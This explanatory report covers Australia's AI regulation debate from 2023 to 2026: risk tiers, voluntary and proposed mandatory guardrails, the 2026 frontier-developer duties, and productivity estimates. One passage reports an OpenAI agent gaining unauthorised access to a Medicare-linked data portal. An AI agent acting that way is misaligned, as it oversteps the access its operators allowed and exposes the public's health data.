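Most of these groups supported regulating AI in proportion to risk, but several criticised the draft's three risk levels. McCalman and colleagues argued that a system can't be given one overall level of risk, because it may be likely to discriminate unfairly but unlikely to spread misinformation. Since controls that work against one danger may do nothing about the other, fixed duties for each level would leave some dangers untreated and make companies pay for controls they didn't need. They proposed updating existing laws for each kind of use instead, with a new expert body to help regulators.

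The Business Council of Australia objected that the draft treated self-driving cars as high risk, although automated vehicles had operated safely for years at mines and on farms, often to keep workers out of danger. The draft classed chess programs as low risk but still expected training for their users, and the council could not see what harm this would prevent. The council wanted substantial changes to the draft but supported a risk-based approach.

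Electronic Frontiers Australia doubted that regulators could rate the risks of new technology at all, arguing that a risk assessment without records of past incidents was speculation. It also supported a category of unacceptable risk. The two positions are compatible because a society can reject social scoring on principle without calculating how often it will go wrong.

Davis and colleagues would define risk by its effect on people's legal rights and on Australian democracy, then consider both severity and likelihood. They would rate an unwanted soft-drink advertisement as less severe than racial discrimination in a home loan application. Their definition gives judgements of severity a firmer basis, but estimating likelihood still requires evidence that new systems lack.

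Another question was who would choose the risk level. Reset.Tech Australia warned that companies would have an incentive to rate their own systems too low, and said regulators or legislators should write the criteria. It also wanted outside review to extend beyond the highest-risk uses. The Australian Retailers Association wanted standard criteria because small businesses lacked the resources for detailed assessments. But standard criteria are less able to reflect the details of each use, which was the Gradient Institute's main concern. Simplifying the system for small businesses would therefore make it harder to match duties to risks.

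### CEDA's views on the same questions

In 2022, CEDA offered education and case studies, which resemble the voluntary measures the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry supported, but CEDA did not present them as a substitute for law. Davis and colleagues saw the same gap between principles and practice and concluded that Australia needed law reform. CEDA's call for open reporting is close to the Business Council's idea of disclosure, though CEDA did not say whether the law should require the reports.

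CEDA quoted an AI professional who had told its 2020 forum that it was "surprisingly easy to break the law" with AI. This implies that existing law applies to AI, as the business groups argued, but not that the law is adequate. CEDA also saw uncertainty about how organisations collected and used biometric information, and warned that misuse could damage trust in new technology more broadly. auDA, Digital Rights Watch and Electronic Frontiers Australia all supported bans on some biometric uses, but CEDA proposed none in that report.

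CEDA advised weighing benefits and harms case by case. This fits well with the Gradient Institute's objection to fixed risk levels, but CEDA meant the advice for managers rather than lawmakers. Tiberio Caetano, a lead author of the institute's submission, had spoken at CEDA's workshops, but the submission isn't evidence of CEDA's view.

CEDA's 2026 call for "light-touch" regulation is closer to the business side. Communications Alliance used the same phrase in 2023, though it was writing specifically about AI and CEDA was not.

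## What the government decided, and whether regulation slows adoption

The government replied to the consultation in January 2024 by promising to consider binding rules for high-risk uses of AI. It proposed such rules that September, moved away from them in December 2025, and in 2026 planned a different set for data centres and the developers of the most advanced models. By early December 2026 neither set had become law.

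### The interim response

In its interim response, the Australian Government concluded that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm from AI. It would consider mandatory safeguards for developers and deployers of AI where harm could be difficult or impossible to reverse. It had not decided whether to amend existing laws or write a new one. Low-risk uses, such as automating a company's internal processes, would continue largely without new rules.

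The government reported broad agreement that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough for systems that could cause harm, although some business groups had asked for voluntary measures first. Respondents named at least ten legal frameworks that might need changes. They disagreed about what counted as high-risk, and the government accepted that the definition needed more work. In the meantime, it promised to develop a voluntary safety standard with industry, look at options for labelling AI-generated material, and appoint an expert group to advise on binding rules.

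The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, was more cautious about new law. Its *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), also published that January, recommends comparing the risk of an AI system with what would happen without it. A self-driving car, for example, should be compared with a licensed human driver rather than a world without road deaths. If the risk is still serious, the government should check whether existing law covers it. European officials had worried that AI could use inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long, but Australia already limits driving hours, so it would not need an AI law to forbid this.

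The commission concluded that regulators should wait to see which uses and harms developed. Waiting is reasonable when a company can reverse the harm or compensate the people affected, but it is harder to defend for the irreversible harms that most concerned the government.

### The voluntary standard and the proposed guardrails

The department released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in August 2024. It contained ten "guardrails", or practices for managing risk, that any organisation could adopt. In September the department published a paper proposing to make nearly the same guardrails mandatory by law for high-risk AI. It told businesses that adopting the voluntary standard would help them prepare for future regulation.

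The mandatory duties would require developers and deployers to test systems before and during use, share information with users, authorities and other companies in the supply chain, and take responsibility for managing risks. The main difference from the voluntary list was the last item, which was demonstrating and certifying compliance instead of consulting the people affected.

The department proposed to define high-risk uses through a set of principles, and to cover general-purpose models separately. It asked for views on three ways to make the guardrails binding:

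- add them to existing laws, one field at a time;
- pass framework legislation and amend existing laws to work with it, much as the Human Technology Institute had suggested in 2023;
- pass an AI Act covering the whole economy.

### What became of the guardrails

The government did not introduce a bill for any of these options. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, the Productivity Commission recommended against mandatory guardrails in an August 2025 interim report. That October the government issued its Guidance for AI Adoption, which condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six "essential practices" that were also voluntary.

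The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 completed the change. It did not include the mandatory guardrails. The government would instead rely first on existing, largely technology-neutral laws to deal with harm, and a new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test AI systems and work with regulators. The plan aimed to capture AI's economic benefits, spread them fairly and keep Australians safe.

Eight days later, the Productivity Commission welcomed this decision in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) and raised three objections to the guardrails. First, the department had proposed them before finding out which risks existing laws covered. Second, it had suggested treating every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could include ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. Third, the guardrails regulated a company's processes rather than the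 harm it caused. Some industries already had similar requirements, so a maker of medical software, for example, might have to prove the same thing twice.

The third objection is strong for medical devices but weaker where existing law is hard to enforce. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, for example, but a rejected applicant may be unable to prove it if the employer has no record of how its AI ranked applicants. The Human Technology Institute and a national research centre on automated decisions argued that existing laws needed the guardrails to work properly. The commission replied that this was not true of all laws, but some might still need them.

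The commission wanted each agency to review its own laws for gaps first. Treasury had already found that consumer law might need a clearer definition of "manufacturer", because several companies can contribute to one AI product. The medicines regulator found its law largely appropriate, but it had similar problems with definitions. The Human Technology Institute wanted these reviews to go ahead alongside the guardrails, so that they would not delay protection.

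The government had set the guardrails aside but had not ruled them out permanently. The commission still wanted the government to commit explicitly to using AI-specific law only as a last resort, and accepted that the government might reconsider the guardrails once the reviews and any resulting reforms were complete.

Parliament changed some general laws in this period. A 2024 amendment to the Criminal Code made it an offence to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI. Parliament also passed the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. Further rules under that Act take effect on 10 December 2026, according to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026). They include a duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies, much like the one mentioned in the 2023 discussion paper.

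### The plans of 2026

In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, given at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate their design, and the government aimed to bring legislation to Parliament in early 2027.

Most of the specific duties concerned large data centres. Their operators would have to pay the full cost of connecting to the electricity grid, supply at least as much power as they used, and minimise water use. Albanese also promised that artists and journalists would control whether companies could train AI on their work. The speech set out no duties for employers that use AI to choose job applicants, although the EU's law treats recruitment as high-risk.

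Law firms emphasised different parts of the plan. White & Case said it reversed the move away from regulation and told companies to expect enforceable duties specific to AI. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) focuses on power, water and planning approvals, and notes that copyright reform remained unresolved. The plan was a clear move towards binding rules, but in July those rules had little to do with how AI systems behave.

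That changed after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported the breach in September, and the government commissioned a rapid review. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. One was to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with what people intended. Another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation. Accepting these two committed the government only to considering the measures.

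On the same day, Albanese announced safety and security duties for frontier AI companies. The companies would have to report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation of their models, and maintain security controls throughout development and use. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of each company's safety framework among the duties. A new regulator would enforce the duties and could seek significant penalties.

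Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes these measures as part of the legislation that Albanese had announced in July. They were still proposals, although Mills's headline says that Australia "legislates" the duties. The article says the legislation is expected in early 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government had set no date for introducing it.

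Unions strongly supported both the duties and the regulator, according to the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. The government said the rules would also help business by building trust and attracting investment.

The November plan is much narrower than the 2024 guardrails, which would have covered developers and deployers in any high-risk setting. Under the guardrails, a hospital or employer using AI might have had duties of its own. The new duties would apply only to companies that develop the most advanced models, which is closer to the Gradient Institute's 2023 proposal for frontier models.

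The Medicare breach is also a useful test of the Productivity Commission's "last resort" principle. Unauthorised access to a computer system was already illegal, so the harm was not new. But a ban on hacking doesn't require a developer to report what its agent has done, or to let outsiders test the model. A new rule that isn't specific to AI could require any company to report a breach that its software causes. Independent testing of frontier models is harder to require without an AI-specific rule.

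### How much productivity is at stake

In its December 2025 report, the Productivity Commission argued that badly designed regulation could deprive Australia of much of AI's economic benefit. It estimated that AI would probably raise multifactor productivity by more than 2.3% over a decade. This would raise labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by about 4.3% and add about $116 billion to GDP.

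The commission began with an estimate for the United States by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Like him, it used Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the share of the economy that a technology affects by the average productivity gain in that share. It kept his figure for the tasks AI could affect but changed two other assumptions.

| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
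| Share of those tasks where using AI would be profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Multifactor productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of automating tasks at 2022 prices with the savings. The commission expected AI to be profitable more often because computing was getting cheaper and many companies could share one product. It assumed that half of AI adoption would use custom systems, profitable for 50% of tasks, and half would use ready-made ones, profitable for 90%, for an average of 70%.

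The second change concerns what AI saves. Both estimates are based on AI cutting the labour needed for an affected task by 21.5%. If AI saves only labour, which receives about 53% of income in Australia, multifactor productivity rises by 11.4%. But AI may also save capital, because a programmer who finishes sooner frees a laptop and office space. If it saves both, the gain is the full 21.5%. The commission assumed that half of uses would save only labour and half would save both, which gives a gain of about 16.4%.

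It then divided the 2.3% gain by labour's 53% share to get a 4.3% gain in labour productivity. This calculation assumes that investment grows along with output, so each worker also has more equipment.

The assumption about profitable uses affects the result most. If the commission had changed only that figure, the result would have been about 1.6%, compared with about 0.75% if it had changed only the gain per task. The higher figure for profitable uses is plausible, but the equal split between custom and ready-made systems is a judgement rather than a measurement.

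Other studies estimate the multifactor productivity gain at between 0.5% and 13%, and the commission acknowledged considerable uncertainty. Slow uptake, or a shift of workers into less productive industries, could reduce the gain, while new products and faster scientific research could increase it. Per Capita's *Submission to the Productivity Commission's Five pillars of productivity inquiry* (2025) warns that the benefits are neither clear nor guaranteed, and that the debate leaves out downsides such as harm to workers and breaches of privacy.

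These figures estimate the effect of AI, not the effect of regulating it. The commission said it could not directly estimate the impact of AI reforms. Under its method, if rules made AI unprofitable for a tenth of the tasks where it would otherwise pay, the estimated gain would shrink by a tenth, or about $12 billion of GDP. But the commission did not show that the guardrails would have had an effect of that size, and the calculation leaves out the value of any harm they would have prevented.

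Like the Business Council of Australia in 2023, the commission cited the GDPR as evidence that regulation can slow innovation. After the law took effect, data storage by European firms fell by 26% and venture investment in European technology fell by 24%, both relative to the United States. Another study found that the number of new apps entering the global market fell by half. The commission noted that most of this research covered only the short term and that changes in market concentration might explain some of the effects. The guardrails might also have had smaller costs than the GDPR, because they would have applied only to high-risk AI, while the GDPR covers personal data across most of the economy.

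### Whether uncertainty is the larger problem

Companies may also delay using AI because they don't know what the rules will be. Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, a paper for the Human Technology Institute and the e61 Institute, an economic research organisation. A company that adopts AI may have to retrain its staff, buy equipment and reorganise its work, and it can't easily recover those costs if the law later changes, so unclear rules make waiting more attractive.

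Brennan and colleagues compared three models of regulation:

- **The permissive model**, which they associated with recent US federal policy, avoids new rules for AI and may exempt it from some existing ones. Companies can adopt AI quickly, but a scandal may lead to sudden new rules, and state governments may write conflicting laws of their own.
- **The prescriptive model**, used in the EU's AI Act, sets detailed duties for particular uses. Companies know their obligations at first, but the rules may date quickly and cost small firms proportionally more.
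- **The pragmatic model** applies existing technology-neutral laws to AI and adds specific rules only where those laws fail. It adapts more easily, but companies still face uncertainty if regulators lack money or don't explain how the law applies.

A company that wants to use AI to choose job applicants could start at once under the permissive model, but might have to replace the system if the law changed. Under the prescriptive model, it would follow a list of duties for recruitment software, even if some did little to reduce the risk. Under the pragmatic model, it would have to comply with discrimination and privacy law, and would depend on regulators to explain how those laws applied to its software.

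Brennan and colleagues preferred the pragmatic model, which is close to the Productivity Commission's position. Both wanted to use existing law first and allowed for AI-specific rules where it failed, so they differed more in emphasis. The commission warned that new AI-specific laws would create uncertainty, because courts would need to interpret them and they might overlap with older laws. Brennan and colleagues put more weight on the uncertainty the government had already created by holding several consultations without giving a clear direction.

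Their evidence comes mostly from research on economic and policy uncertainty in general. Past increases in uncertainty in Australia were associated with much slower growth in employment and business investment. Other studies linked uncertainty about policy to lower investment, especially in industries that depend heavily on government decisions. These findings are a good reason to expect a similar effect with AI, but they don't show how large it would be. Brennan and colleagues considered the evidence strongest for decisions within a company, such as whether to automate a task, and weaker for effects on whole industries.

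Companies told the Productivity Commission about both problems. The Australian Information Industry Association reported a "wait-and-see" effect on investment while the government decided on its rules. MYOB, which makes accounting software, asked what would happen to the guardrails and who would be legally responsible for AI systems. Montu, a healthcare company, feared excessive regulation but said a lack of clear rules also created risks. These statements support the argument about uncertainty, although companies have a reason to exaggerate the effects of rules they would have to follow.

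In 2024 the government listed low public trust as a barrier to adoption, along with regulatory uncertainty, weak skills and cost. Binding rules could therefore increase adoption if they raised trust, even while they added compliance costs. CEDA had made a similar argument about good governance within organisations, but neither the commission nor Brennan and colleagues measured this effect for AI law.

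Adoption figures suggest that regulation is only part of the explanation. In early 2025, 82% of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those with four or fewer, although neither group was subject to a general AI law. Small firms may find legal uncertainty harder to manage, but they also have less money and fewer specialists. The commission found that Australian businesses seemed to be adopting AI more slowly than those in similar countries, but was unsure how much government policy contributed.

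When the government moved away from the guardrails in December 2025, it removed an expected burden and reduced uncertainty at the same time. If businesses then invested more, either change could be the reason, and more data on adoption in Australia would not by itself show which. Evidence from a government that passes a strict but clear law would help distinguish the two, because such a law raises compliance costs while reducing uncertainty. An increase in investment would suggest that uncertainty had been the larger obstacle, and a decrease would suggest that the burden was.

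Researchers could test whether regulation slows adoption by following companies whose uses of AI fall just inside or just outside a high-risk category. They would compare the two groups' spending on AI and output per hour before the government proposed the law, after it passed, and after enforcement began. They would also need to measure harm to customers and workers, since a law that slows adoption may still do more good than harm. The EU's AI Act would suit this study better than Australia's planned legislation, because the Australian duties would fall on frontier developers and data centres rather than on most businesses that use AI.
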